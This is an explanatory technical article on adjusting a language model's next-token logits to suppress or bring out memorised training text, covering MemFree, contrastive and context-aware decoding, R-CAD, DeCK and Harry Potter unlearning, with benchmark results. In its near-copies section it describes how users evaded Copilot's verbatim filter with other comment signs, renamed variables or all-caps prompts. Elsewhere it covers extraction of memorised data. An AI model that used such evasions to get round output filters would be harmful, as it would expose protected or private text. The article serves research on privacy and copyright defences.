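# Adjusting a language model's logits to suppress or bring out memorised text, without retraining the model

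## How next-token scores can be changed, and what counts as memorised

Large language models can reproduce parts of their training text, sometimes word for word. A developer who faces a copyright claim or a request to delete someone's personal data could in principle retrain the model without the text in question, but retraining a large model costs far too much to do on request. A cheaper family of methods leaves the model unchanged and suppresses memorised text by raising or lowering the scores of the candidates just before the software picks each word. Reversing the sign of the adjustment brings memorised text out, which helps auditors find out what a model was trained on.

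### Tokens, logits and softmax

A language model takes in and puts out tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, it computes one number for every token in that vocabulary. These numbers are the logits. A logit can take any value, positive or negative, and means nothing by itself; only the gaps between logits matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

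P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

What follows relies mostly on two properties of softmax. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels between the numerator and denominator of the softmax fraction. Adding a constant to a single logit multiplies that token's odds relative to every other token. Adding 1 multiplies them by about 2.7, and adding 3 by about 20.

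The software then picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities, often after dividing all the logits by a number called the temperature. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution, and one close to 0 amounts to greedy decoding. The probability of a whole continuation is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a combined probability of about 0.005, so a modest change to the probability of every token has a large effect on the probability of a long passage.

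### What counts as memorised

*The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists around ten definitions of memorisation in current use. The most common test for verbatim memorisation follows *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows a k-token prefix in the training data and the model produces it when prompted with that prefix under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data include someone's phone number after the words "My phone number is", and the model continues those words with the right digits, it has memorised the number.

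In the experiments, the string was always the last 50 tokens of a passage. On a sample weighted toward heavily repeated text, a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters completed about 40% of passages from its own training set. A GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on different data, completed about 6% of the same passages, mostly number sequences and stock phrases that any competent model can guess. The largest GPT-Neo model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450, so a defence that works against short prompts may still fail against long ones.

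One greedy attempt can also miss text that a few random attempts would find. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a Pythia model with 12 billion parameters reproduces a training passage correctly for 36 tokens. The correct next token is only the model's second choice, so greedy decoding picks a different one and never returns to the training text. Sampling from the 40 most probable tokens at each step produces the full 50-token ending 16.2% of the time. The paper therefore takes the number of attempts into account. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ. For this passage, 17 attempts give a 95% chance.

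A correct completion is weaker evidence of memorisation when the string is short. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) prompted OLMo 2 32B with Wikipedia passages from its training period and with matched passages from after its training cutoff. With ten-token endings, the model completed 7.54% of the training passages, but the same test also flagged 1.84% of the later passages, which the model could not have memorised. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore ordinary predictability. With 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%.

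Cooper and colleagues distinguish memorisation from extractable memorisation, which earlier work conflated. A passage is memorised if the model gives it more probability than comparable unseen text ever gets. It is extractably memorised only if the model also generates it within a realistic number of attempts. For Llama 3.1 70B and *The Da Vinci Code*, 68.5% of the book meets the first condition, while the model reproduces 12.3% verbatim within 100,000 attempts. A method that lowers a passage's probability can make it no longer extractable, but it is much harder to say whether the passage is then no longer memorised.

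Memorisation can also be defined by comparing models. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) defines the memorisation of a text as the average performance on it of models trained with that text, minus the average performance of models trained without it. Carlini and colleagues point out that this requires training hundreds or thousands of models, which is impractical at full size. Most of the methods covered here make the same comparison but use only one model trained on the text and one that was not, so they produce a single noisy estimate instead of an average.

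A model may correctly answer where an author was born without being able to recite a line of the biography. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) call this factual memorisation and test it with questions about facts that the model has seen only inside documents. They trained models on documents about invented events, mixed into ordinary web text at a rate of 5%. They report that models very often learn a fact without memorising verbatim any of the documents that contain it. When the invented documents made up half or all of the training mix, the models seemed to recite the documents without learning the facts. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same split between factual and verbatim memorisation in the research literature.

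A method that adjusts logits can target a verbatim passage token by token, because each step has exactly one right token. A fact can be worded in any number of ways, and the method has to account for all of them.

### The general formula

Much of the field shares one line of arithmetic. Take a target model, whose output needs adjusting, and two auxiliary models: p, which saw the text in training, and q, which did not. At every step, for every token:

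adjusted logit = target logit + α × (logit of q − logit of p)

The number α is the steering strength. A logit equals the log of the token's probability plus a constant that is the same for all tokens at that step, and softmax ignores such constants. So the logit difference in brackets is, for practical purposes, log(q/p), and exponentiating both sides gives

adjusted probability ∝ target probability × (q/p)^α

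where ∝ means "proportional to": the results still need rescaling so that they add up to 1. Where p and q agree, the ratio is close to 1 and the target's own probability stands. Where p rates a token far above q, presumably because p saw the text, the token goes down.

Suppose a training passage contains the words "she lifted the lantern", the text so far ends at "the", and the next token has only three candidates.

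| Next token | Target | p | q | q/p | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lantern | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.025 | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.9994 |
| lamp | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 4.17 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.0004 |
| candle | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 6.00 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.0002 |

With α = 1, the three products are 0.90 × 0.025 = 0.0225, 0.06 × 4.17 = 0.25 and 0.04 × 6 = 0.24. Dividing by their sum, 0.5125, gives "lantern" a probability of about 0.04. Setting α = −1 inverts each ratio and raises the probability of "lantern" above 0.99.

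In the α = 0.5 column, "lantern" has lost more than half its probability but is still the most probable token, so greedy decoding still outputs it. It stops being the most probable at an α of about 0.53. If every token in a fifty-token passage behaved as "lantern" does at α = 0.5, the adjustment would not change the output of greedy decoding, but the chance of sampling the whole passage would drop from about 0.005 to about 5 × 10⁻²¹. The same setting can therefore look like a complete failure or a complete success depending on how extraction is defined, which matters when a paper reports results under only one definition.

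The result for α = 1 also lies close to q's own distribution. If p matched the target exactly, p and the target would cancel and the output would be q, usually a much smaller and weaker model. The method keeps the target's abilities only to the extent that p and q share the same weaknesses, which then cancel in the ratio and leave the effect of the text.

### Where the arithmetic came from

The formula began as a way to make models less offensive. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on toxic internet comments (the "anti-expert") and another on harmless ones (the "expert"). They then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's, multiplied the difference by α = 2, and added the result to the logits of GPT-2 Large. For ordinary prompts, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 0.52 to about 0.13. Auxiliaries built on the smallest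 GPT-2 lowered it slightly further, to 0.12, though the text became less fluent. Using small models to steer a larger one keeps the method's compute requirements down.

In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) set out to improve the prose that language models generate. They noticed that the faults of large models, such as repetition and drifting off topic, are worse in small ones, so they subtracted a small model's log-probabilities from those of a large model in the same family, for example OPT-125M from OPT-13B. Neither model needed further training. In the general formula, the large model is the target, the small one is p, and q is a constant that drops out.

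Researchers have repeatedly reinvented this arithmetic under new names. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, trace it through image generation, question answering over retrieved documents and reasoning tasks, and use it to amplify what fine-tuning added to a model.

A well-known flaw of subtraction is that it can give a high score to a very unlikely token if the subtracted model gives that token an even lower probability than the target model does. Li and colleagues give the example of "NetMessage", a nonsense continuation in a passage about Barack Obama's birth in Hawaii. The large model gave it a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ and the small one 8 × 10⁻¹⁴, so it scored highest of all, well above the correct answer. Subtraction can also score an obvious token too low. After the first half of "unicorn", both models give the second half a probability of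 about 99%, so its score is close to zero and worse candidates score higher.

They fix this with a plausibility threshold that keeps only tokens to which the large model gives at least one tenth of its top token's probability. This removes "NetMessage" and leaves only the right ending after "unic".

This remedy can, however, prevent a method from suppressing memorised text. In the lantern example, one tenth of the target's top probability is 0.09. "Lamp" and "candle" both fall below it, so "lantern" is the only candidate left, and no value of α can remove it. Liu and colleagues also cut off improbable tokens before steering, keeping the most probable ones that together reach 0.9, which would have the same effect here. The target is most confident on memorised passages, so a method that suppresses them needs a looser threshold, or one based on another model. Setting it at one tenth of q's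 top probability would keep "lamp" and "candle" and remove "lantern". The original threshold doesn't cause this problem when the aim is to bring memorised text out.

Why contrastive decoding improves text at all was unclear until Chang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding*, gave a proof under two assumptions. The first is that each token's logit changes along a straight line as the logarithm of model size grows. The second is that the small model's logits carry a temperature T greater than 1. Then, for any token,

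large − small/T = (1 − 1/T) × [large + (large − small)/(T − 1)]

The expression in square brackets extrapolates from the small model's logit past the large model's to give the logit of a hypothetical, still larger model. With T = 2, the hypothetical model is as far beyond the large one in size, on a logarithmic scale, as the large one is beyond the small. For Pythia models with 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, a pair used in the paper, the hypothetical model would have roughly 680 billion parameters. The factor in front of the brackets only flattens the distribution.

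The method's weakness is that it extrapolates linearly from the two models' scores. Chang and colleagues describe a question to which "bees" is the obvious answer, and both models give it a high score. Only the large model also gives some weight to "invertebrates". Because that token's score rises from the small model to the large one, extrapolation ranks it first, an error they call "obvious blindness". A plausibility threshold reduces the problem, but one strict enough to catch every such case would leave the output with very little variety.

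Carlini and colleagues found that, within a family, larger models memorise two to five times as much as smaller ones. The proof therefore suggests that if contrastive decoding moves the output toward a larger model, it will probably bring out more memorised text. To suppress memorised text instead, the contrasted models have to differ in their training data, and preferably in nothing else. Chang and colleagues explain that contrastive decoding uses models from one family because subtracting a model with different training data reverses that model's leanings, so the output avoids names that model overuses. They treat this reversal as a side effect to guard against, but it is also how subtraction can suppress a text.

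### What "without retraining" means, and how researchers test it

"Without retraining" means that the target model's weights stay unchanged. Contrastive decoding uses existing models, but no existing pair is likely to differ by only one particular book or one person's records, so someone often has to train at least one auxiliary model. This can take little data and computing time. Liu and colleagues got useful steering from about 650 toxic comments and three minutes of fine-tuning on one graphics processor. The auxiliaries also have to run alongside the target at every step, and the operator needs access to the target's scores. When Liu and colleagues steered a GPT-3 model through OpenAI's interface, they could see only the 100 most probable tokens and had to work within those.

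Unlearning means making a model lose specific content. The forget set is the training data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set is the rest. Success is judged against the retrained model, the model that training again on the retain set alone would produce. In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) use the general formula to approximate the retrained model's output.

Researchers often use two tests. The first, *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), fine-tunes a model on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, then tries to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The test checks whether the model favours true answers about those authors over false ones more than a model retrained without them would, and whether it can still answer questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and the wider world.

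For the second test, *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It measures separately whether a model can continue a passage from its opening tokens and whether it can answer questions about the passage. It also tests whether an outsider can detect that the text was in the training data, how well the model performs on the retain set, and how well the method works with larger forget sets and with repeated requests to forget text.

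Both tests have known gaps. TOFU evaluates models on the same questions they were trained on, so *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a toolkit that combines several benchmarks, adds paraphrased versions. *K-Bench* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the leading benchmarks test only one output channel and count a method as successful once that channel stops leaking.

### Four views of how to change the scores

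Researchers disagree about where the adjustment should come from. Some argue that whoever wants to suppress a text usually has a copy of it, so it is simplest to use the text itself, either by blocking its tokens or by comparing the model's scores with and without the text in the prompt. Others want to remove what the text contributed to the model. They use auxiliary models to estimate that contribution and subtract it, including in wordings that no blocklist would contain. A third group prefers to start from a safe model, one that never saw the protected work, and limit how far the output distribution can differ from that model's. A fourth group reverses the sign of α. They argue that the difference between two models reflects what one of them learned, so amplifying it can bring out memorised text.

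## Blocking a known text, or contrasting the model with and without it

A developer who has a copy of the protected text can block its tokens, or contrast the target model with itself, without an auxiliary model or any training.

### MemFree decoding

The crudest filter checks a finished output and discards it if it copies the training data. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) call this retroactive censoring in *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*. GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has an option to withhold suggestions that match about 150 characters of public code. The method fails when the model gives a memorised passage such a high probability that every new attempt reproduces it, leaving the user with no output.

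Their alternative, MemFree decoding, checks each token as the model generates it. It works with n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, and they set n to 10 in their experiments.

1. The model computes its logits and the software proposes a next token.
2. The software joins that token to the nine before it and looks up the resulting 10-gram in a list drawn from the training data.
3. If the 10-gram is on the list, the software sets the token's logit to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero, and picks again from the remaining tokens.
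4. The first token that passes the check joins the text, and the model moves on to the next step.

The model doesn't have to run again after MemFree rejects a token, because it has already computed the logits for the alternatives. In the lantern example, blocking "lantern" leaves "lamp" with a probability of 0.6 and "candle" with 0.4. MemFree also blocks the token before any cut-off that keeps only the most probable tokens, so a plausibility threshold can't leave the memorised token as the only candidate.

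Searching the whole training set at every token would take far too long. The Pile, which the GPT-Neo models were trained on, is about 800 gigabytes. To make the check practical, Ippolito and colleagues check only the 10-gram that ends in the new token, since the earlier ones have already passed. They list only 10-grams that occur at least ten times, because models mostly memorise repeated text, and store the list in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits.

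To add a 10-gram to the filter, the software runs it through seven hash functions, each of which points to one bit, and sets those bits to 1. To look up a 10-gram, it checks whether all seven of its bits are 1. The filter never misses a 10-gram on the list. It does occasionally flag one that isn't, because other entries happen to have set the same bits. For N entries and a false-alarm rate f, the filter needs

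bits = −N × ln(f) / (ln 2)²

At the 1% false-positive rate used, the filter needs about 9.6 bits per entry, however long the n-gram is. It takes up 1.6 gigabytes, but would take up 40.5 gigabytes if it held every 10-gram in the Pile. One processor core can do 10,000 lookups in about 50 milliseconds, far more than a typical output needs.

The main test gave the models the first 50 tokens of each of 30,000 passages from the Pile and compared the next 50 tokens they generated with the original. Without the filter, the 6-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model reproduced more than 12,000 of the continuations verbatim. With the filter, it reproduced four, which were not on the filter's list because each occurs fewer than ten times in the Pile. The filter changed fewer than five tokens in most outputs.

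The filter also blocks unobjectionable text. Ten tokens are enough to cover "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog". In BillSum, a test that asks for summaries of US bills, 88.6% of the reference summaries contain at least one listed 10-gram, often part of the name of a statute. In one Russian test, almost all of the reference texts contain one, because GPT-Neo's vocabulary breaks non-English words into many tokens, so ten tokens cover little text.

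### Near-copies

Ippolito and colleagues built MemFree largely to show that even a perfect filter against verbatim copying gives, in the words of their paper's title, "a False Sense of Privacy".

The trouble is that the filter removes only one candidate and leaves the rest of the distribution alone, so the model continues with its next choice, which is often a variant of the blocked word. The text so far is still almost identical to the training passage, so the model goes on reproducing it. The filter can't act again until ten consecutive tokens match, so a whole passage can get through with one small change in every ten tokens. In their examples, "Wildlife" became "Wildife", "claim" became "claims" and "and" became "&".

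To measure this they used BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many short word sequences two texts share, and counted anything above 0.75 as approximately memorised. The filter removed nearly all verbatim copying, but a great deal of overlap remained. The average score stayed near 0.6 at every model size, though this was well below what the larger models scored without the filter. Counting near-copies also raised the measured memorisation of undefended models, by up to a factor of two. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) likewise finds substantially more memorisation when near-copies are counted.

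Users can also get around an exact filter, sometimes by accident. Copilot would not complete the fast inverse square root function from the game *Quake*. When the prompt began with the comment sign from another programming language, Copilot produced the whole function, with a comment sign in front of every line. Giving the variables French names also got around the filter. In a separate test, one version of GPT-3 was given the first 100 words of each of 42 open-source licences and continued 30 of them nearly word for word. When the prompts were entirely in capitals, it still continued 13 this way, also in capitals, which an exact filter wouldn't recognise.

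Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, tested MemFree on Llama 2 models with a news article in the prompt, as if a web search had retrieved it. The output was often a garbled near-copy of the article. In one case, "2008 Atlantic hurricane season" became the "200" season, which made the fact wrong but left the source recognisable. MemFree also changed $12,000 to "$12,00" in the response to an arithmetic question.

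In another case, an article about maternal deaths in Peru, MemFree did paraphrase the text. The longest run of words shared with the original fell from 139 to 4, while a score for similarity of meaning fell only from 0.98 to 0.90. Whether that is a failure depends on why someone wanted the text blocked. US copyright law protects wording but not facts, so the publisher of the Peru article has much less reason to complain than the publisher of the hurricane article. For a person whose medical history is in the training data, a fluent paraphrase is as bad as the original. A phone number may take up fewer than ten tokens, and the filter would then stop the model from repeating the original sentence but not from giving the number in a new one.

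Blocking shorter n-grams prevents more copying but also disrupts more text that isn't copied. With n set to 24, Wei and colleagues found no loss in the model's ability to answer questions about the articles. With n set to 6, its score fell from 53.9 to 47.3, and the model still produced near-copies.

*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (2025) keeps the Bloom filter but edits finished text instead of changing tokens one at a time. Its system, BloomScrub, uses the filter to find copied quotations in the model's output and has a model rewrite them. It repeats this until no quotation exceeds a set length, and declines to answer if rewriting can't achieve that. This should avoid most of the garbling, because the rewriting model works on whole sentences. But the stopping rule still checks only for verbatim quotations.

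### Making the prompt outweigh memory

The contrasting methods originally addressed a different problem, that models ignore information in their prompts. In *Trusting Your Evidence*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, then asked how many World Cups Argentina had won. The model answered "Two", which was the correct answer when its training data were collected.

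Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model on the question with the document and again without it. The run without the document shows what the model would answer from memory, and the method subtracts it:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with document − α × logit without document

In the general formula, the model with the document in its prompt is both the target and q, and the same model without the document is p. Suppose "Two" has a probability of 0.5 with the document and 0.9 without it, while "Three" has 0.4 with it and 0.05 without it. With α = 1, "Two" scores 0.5 × (0.5/0.9) = 0.28 and "Three" scores 0.4 × (0.4/0.05) = 3.2. The adjustment therefore takes "Three" from slightly less likely than "Two" to more than ten times as likely.

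Shi and colleagues tested this on two sets of questions where the memorised answer is wrong. NQ-Swap replaces the answer in a question's supporting document with a random name, which the model should then give. In MemoTrap, the model is told to give a well-known proverb a different ending, for example to complete "Better late than" so that it ends on "early".

| Model | Test | Ordinary decoding | Context-aware decoding (α = 1) |
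|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 30B | NQ-Swap | 9.6% | 37.7% |
| LLaMA 30B | MemoTrap | 25.8% | 50.6% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | NQ-Swap | 73.0% | 77.1% |
| FLAN-T5 11B | MemoTrap | 82.0% | 88.7% |

The gains are large for LLaMA, though it still gets about half the proverbs wrong. FLAN-T5, which was fine-tuned to follow instructions, had less room to improve. Its score on the original questions, with unaltered documents, dropped from 85.5% to 82.5%. FLAN-T5 had seen that dataset in training, so the method was probably subtracting memory that helped it answer. Among the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, the gain on both tests grew with size. This fits Carlini and colleagues' finding that larger models memorise more.

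Unlike most ways to suppress memorised text, context-aware decoding doesn't require anyone to specify the memorised answer, because the run without the document supplies it. But someone has to provide a document with a better answer. If the document has no bearing on the next token, both runs give the same logits, so there is no difference to apply and the model recites as before. Researchers are still refining the method to make models more faithful to their context, most recently in *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

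### Subtracting the protected passage

Turning the contrast round gives a method aimed at a particular text. Wei and colleagues call it reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD. The software searches a store of protected texts for the passage closest to the user's request, puts it in the prompt for one of the two runs, and subtracts whatever that run favours:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit without passage − α × logit with passage

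Here the prompted model plays the part of an auxiliary model that has memorised the text, which saves having to train one.

The imitation isn't perfect, and suppression becomes harder the better the model knows the passage. R-CAD puts the closest rival ahead of the memorised token only if seeing the passage in the prompt raises the memorised token's odds over that rival beyond their original value to the power (1 + α)/α. With α = 3, odds of 10 to 1 have to rise past about 22 to 1, while odds of 1,000 to 1 have to rise past 10,000 to 1. A model that can already recite a text may not become much surer of it by seeing it again. A larger α reduces the increase needed. Wei and colleagues tried values of 1, 2 and 3, found that suppression improved as α rose, and used 3.

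Their benchmark, CoTaEval, compares ways of complying with a takedown request. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on CNN articles so that it would have text to recite. They gave it the opening of each of 1,000 articles and compared its continuation with the original on eight measures of similarity. The win rate in the table is the chance that a method does better than another method picked at random, on a random article and measure. The F1 score measures how closely the model's answers to questions about the protected articles match the correct answers.

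| Method | Win rate | F1 on protected articles | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 19.6% | 40.5 | 1.00× |
| Instruction not to reproduce copyrighted text | 54.1% | 33.4 | 1.00× |
| MemFree (n = 6) | 24.8% | 36.2 | 0.94× |
| R-CAD (α = 3) | 41.7% | 40.5 | 0.53× |
| Unlearning by retraining to answer "I don't know" | 66.2% | 28.3 | 1.00× |

R-CAD reduces copying much more than MemFree does, but it also impairs the model's knowledge when it is active. Its F1 score of 40.5, identical to the undefended model's, was in effect measured with R-CAD switched off. R-CAD works only when its search finds a close enough match, and a short question doesn't resemble a news article closely enough, so the software fell back on ordinary decoding. When Wei and colleagues made sure that the search found the right article every time, the score dropped to 5.7, and even with α = 1 it was only 14.9.

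This happens because an article in the prompt raises the probability the model gives to the article's facts as well as its wording, and R-CAD subtracts both. Whoever sets the matching threshold therefore has to choose between allowing some copying and losing facts that anyone may use. R-CAD also does not prevent copying from a document that the user or a search engine has put into the prompt, since it is designed to suppress memorised text. MemFree works whether the text was memorised or supplied in the prompt.

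A plain instruction in the prompt did better than R-CAD on the win rate. The instruction works by making the model refuse, and when the model doesn't refuse, it may recite the article exactly as before. A win rate is an average over articles, so a few cases of complete copying can go unnoticed, and those are the most likely to end up in court.

### Facts that resist correction

A developer may also want to replace a fact rather than a passage. The cheapest way is to put the new fact in the prompt, but models sometimes stick to the old one. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding by Contrasting Knowledge*, call such facts stubborn, and found that the new answer often loses by very little. They told Llama 2 7B Chat that the official language of France is English, then asked for the official language of the country of Marcellin Champagnat, a French priest. These were the logits:

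| Answer | Without the edit | With the edit | With the edit − 0.2 × without |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 19.27 | 17.58 | 13.72 |
| English | 12.21 | 17.06 | 14.62 |

The edit raised "English" by almost five points but still left it half a point behind. DeCK subtracts a fraction γ of the log-probabilities computed without the edit. With γ = 0.2, shown in the last column, "English" comes out ahead.

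DeCK also uses a plausibility threshold, which could remove the new answer before the subtraction can make it more likely. To prevent this, Bi and colleagues first add a bonus to tokens related to the edit. On one test with Llama 2 7B, the bonus raised accuracy from 89.1% to 91.3%, so most of the improvement comes from the contrast.

Without the bonus, DeCK ranks tokens just as context-aware decoding does with α = γ/(1 − γ). The best reported setting, γ = 0.2, corresponds to α = 0.25. Setting γ to 0.5 corresponds to the α = 1 that worked well on NQ-Swap, but here it cut Llama 2 13B's accuracy to 48.5%, below the 63.8% it reached with the edit in the prompt and no contrast. This may be because the model reasons step by step before it answers, and most of the tokens in that reasoning have nothing to do with the edit.

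The abstract reports a gain of up to 219% on MQuAKE, a set of questions that require the model to combine an edited fact with others it already knows. For instance, after an edit that changes the British prime minister, the model has to name the new prime minister's spouse. The 219% is the relative increase in accuracy for Llama 3 8B Instruct on the hardest subset, from 14.3% to 45.7%. On the main set of questions, the same model's accuracy rose from 31.6% to 54.7%, a relative gain of 73%.

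In all these tests, the system was given only the relevant edit. When it had to find the right one among all the edits in the dataset, the gain nearly vanished. Llama 2 7B went from 20.7% to 22.4% on the main set and got slightly worse on another subset. Combining DeCK with a different prompting method that breaks each question into smaller ones gave a larger improvement, from 32.6% to 43.1%. MQuAKE measures whether the model adopts the new fact when the prompt contains it. Without the edit in the prompt, the model will again say that people in France speak French.

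### What the operator has to supply

All four methods avoid training, but each needs the right text to hand while the model is running.

| Method | Text needed | Model passes per token |
|---|---|---|
| MemFree | The protected text, as n-grams in a Bloom filter | One |
| Context-aware decoding | A document with the answer the model should give | Two |
| R-CAD | The protected text in full, with a search system | Two |
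| DeCK | The new fact, with a search system if there are many | Two |

The second pass takes a lot of compute because it uses the target model itself, whereas an auxiliary model can be much smaller. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) estimates that context-aware decoding takes twice as much compute as ordinary decoding, and Bi and colleagues report that DeCK takes about 1.6 times as long. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) found that R-CAD halved the speed of Llama 3.1 70B, while MemFree had no measurable effect on it. Both did worse in that comparison than the paper's own method at limiting copying while keeping the output useful.

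R-CAD has to keep the protected text in readable form, which may matter more than the extra computation. If someone has asked a company to delete their personal data, a company using R-CAD would have to keep the data and feed it to the model every time a request came close to it. A Bloom filter contains only bits, so a developer could build one and then delete the original text, although anyone with the filter could still test whether a given phrase is probably in it.

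## Subtracting a model trained to remember the text

An auxiliary model trained on the protected text can replace R-CAD's prompted run, so the software no longer has to search for a matching passage at every request. The storage problem remains, because the auxiliary model can reproduce the text.

This approach trains a model to remember the text, which takes only ordinary training, because nobody has a reliable way to make a model forget. If extra training on a text raises the logits of certain tokens, the text probably favours those tokens, and subtraction can lower their logits again.

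### Who's Harry Potter

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to remove the Harry Potter books from Llama 2 7B Chat. The obvious method, reversing the training signal to penalise correct predictions of the books' text, has two problems. If the book reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising "Harry" mostly damages the model's ability to predict how people introduce themselves. And if the model assigns almost all the probability for Harry's best friend to "Ron" and "Hermione", lowering the probability of "Ron" only raises that of "Hermione".

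Instead, they wanted to know what a model that had never seen the books would predict at each position. To estimate this, they trained a copy of the model further on the books, together with synthetic discussions and articles about them. This copy, the auxiliary model, completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing in the prompt mentions Harry Potter. The estimate is then

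generic logit = target logit − α × max(0, auxiliary logit − target logit)

with α = 5. Without the max, this is the general formula with the auxiliary model as p and the target model itself as q. The max limits the adjustment to tokens whose logits rose during the extra training, which seemed to work better. It also makes the result depend on the overall level of the logits, which softmax would otherwise ignore.

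Here is the formula applied to two prompts from the paper, with invented logits. The first prompt is "He had a scar on his forehead. His name was". The second describes Harry leaving Dumbledore's office to tell his friends some news and ends "On his way to find".

| Prompt ending | Next token | Target logit | Auxiliary logit | Generic logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
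| "His name was" | Harry | 10.0 | 10.8 | 6.0 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| | John | 9.0 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| | Tom | 8.0 | 7.9 | 8.0 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| "On his way to find" | Ron | 12.0 | 11.8 | 12.0 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| | Hermione | 11.5 | 12.1 | 8.5 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| | them | 7.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 0.004 | 0.006 |

The scar prompt works as intended. In the other case, the auxiliary model has learned from the extra training that Harry was looking for Hermione, so only the logit for "Hermione" rises. The subtraction suppresses "Hermione" and makes "Ron" nearly certain. Eldan and Russinovich describe this failure and another that occurs when a prompt is already full of characters' names. The target model's predictions are then so confident that extra training changes almost nothing, which leaves little to subtract.

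They therefore also had GPT-4 draw up a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms with generic replacements, such as "Skyball" for "Quidditch". They ran the target model on the books with these replacements, applied the subtraction to the resulting logits, and took the top token at each position as a label. They then fine-tuned the target model to predict those labels when given the original text. This took about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for the original training.

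So the finished model has new weights, and only the subtraction step works purely on logits. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists the whole method under fine-tuning. The subtraction was also the less effective half of the method. When Eldan and Russinovich made their labels without the dictionary, the model's familiarity with the books never dropped "by more than a factor of 0.3", presumably meaning 30%, and the model completed prompts about Harry's best friends as well as before.

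With both ingredients, the familiarity score, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Scores on general benchmarks fell slightly, for example from 0.577 to 0.557 on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. The model now gave Harry's two best friends as "a talking cat and a dragon", though it still included Hogwarts in a list of famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich published the model and invited others to look for more leaks.

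In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) found that a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to forget the Harry Potter books still knew a lot about them. The familiarity score can miss this knowledge because it mostly counts names and terms from the books, which the fine-tuning teaches the model to avoid. The model did slightly better than the original Llama 2 on short-answer Harry Potter trivia. Simple classifiers trained on its internal activations identified the answers to easy questions as accurately as those trained on the original's. The model had also lost some familiarity with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the films.

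Wang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing Without Remembering*, later tested the subtraction without the dictionary or the final fine-tuning. They used probabilities instead of logits and set α to 1, so the adjusted probability was twice the target model's minus the auxiliary model's. When the task was to forget 5% of the authors in TOFU, the output still scored 96.77 out of 100 on ROUGE, which measures how much of the original answer's wording reappears, compared with 39.56 for the retrained model. Much of this is due to the arithmetic, since if the target model gives a token a probability of 0.98 and the auxiliary model gives it 1.00, the adjusted probability is still 0.96.

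### Unlearning from Logit Difference

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, left the target model's weights alone. Their method, Unlearning from Logit Difference (ULD), subtracts the auxiliary model's logits directly:

adjusted logit = target logit − α × auxiliary logit

They set α to 0.75 for TOFU and 0.5 for Harry Potter. In the general formula, the auxiliary model is p, and q is a constant that drops out, as in contrastive decoding.

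With no q to cancel ordinary language and general knowledge, the auxiliary model must know the forget set and as little else as possible. Ji and colleagues train it on the sum of two losses:

loss = average of −log a(correct next token) over the forget set + 6.5 × average cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and a over the retain set

where a is the auxiliary model's distribution over next tokens. The forget-set term is the ordinary training loss. The retain-set term is smallest when the model gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

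Subtracting a model with uniform predictions doesn't change the target model's answers. Equal probabilities mean equal logits, so the subtraction lowers every target logit by the same amount, which has no effect on the softmax output.

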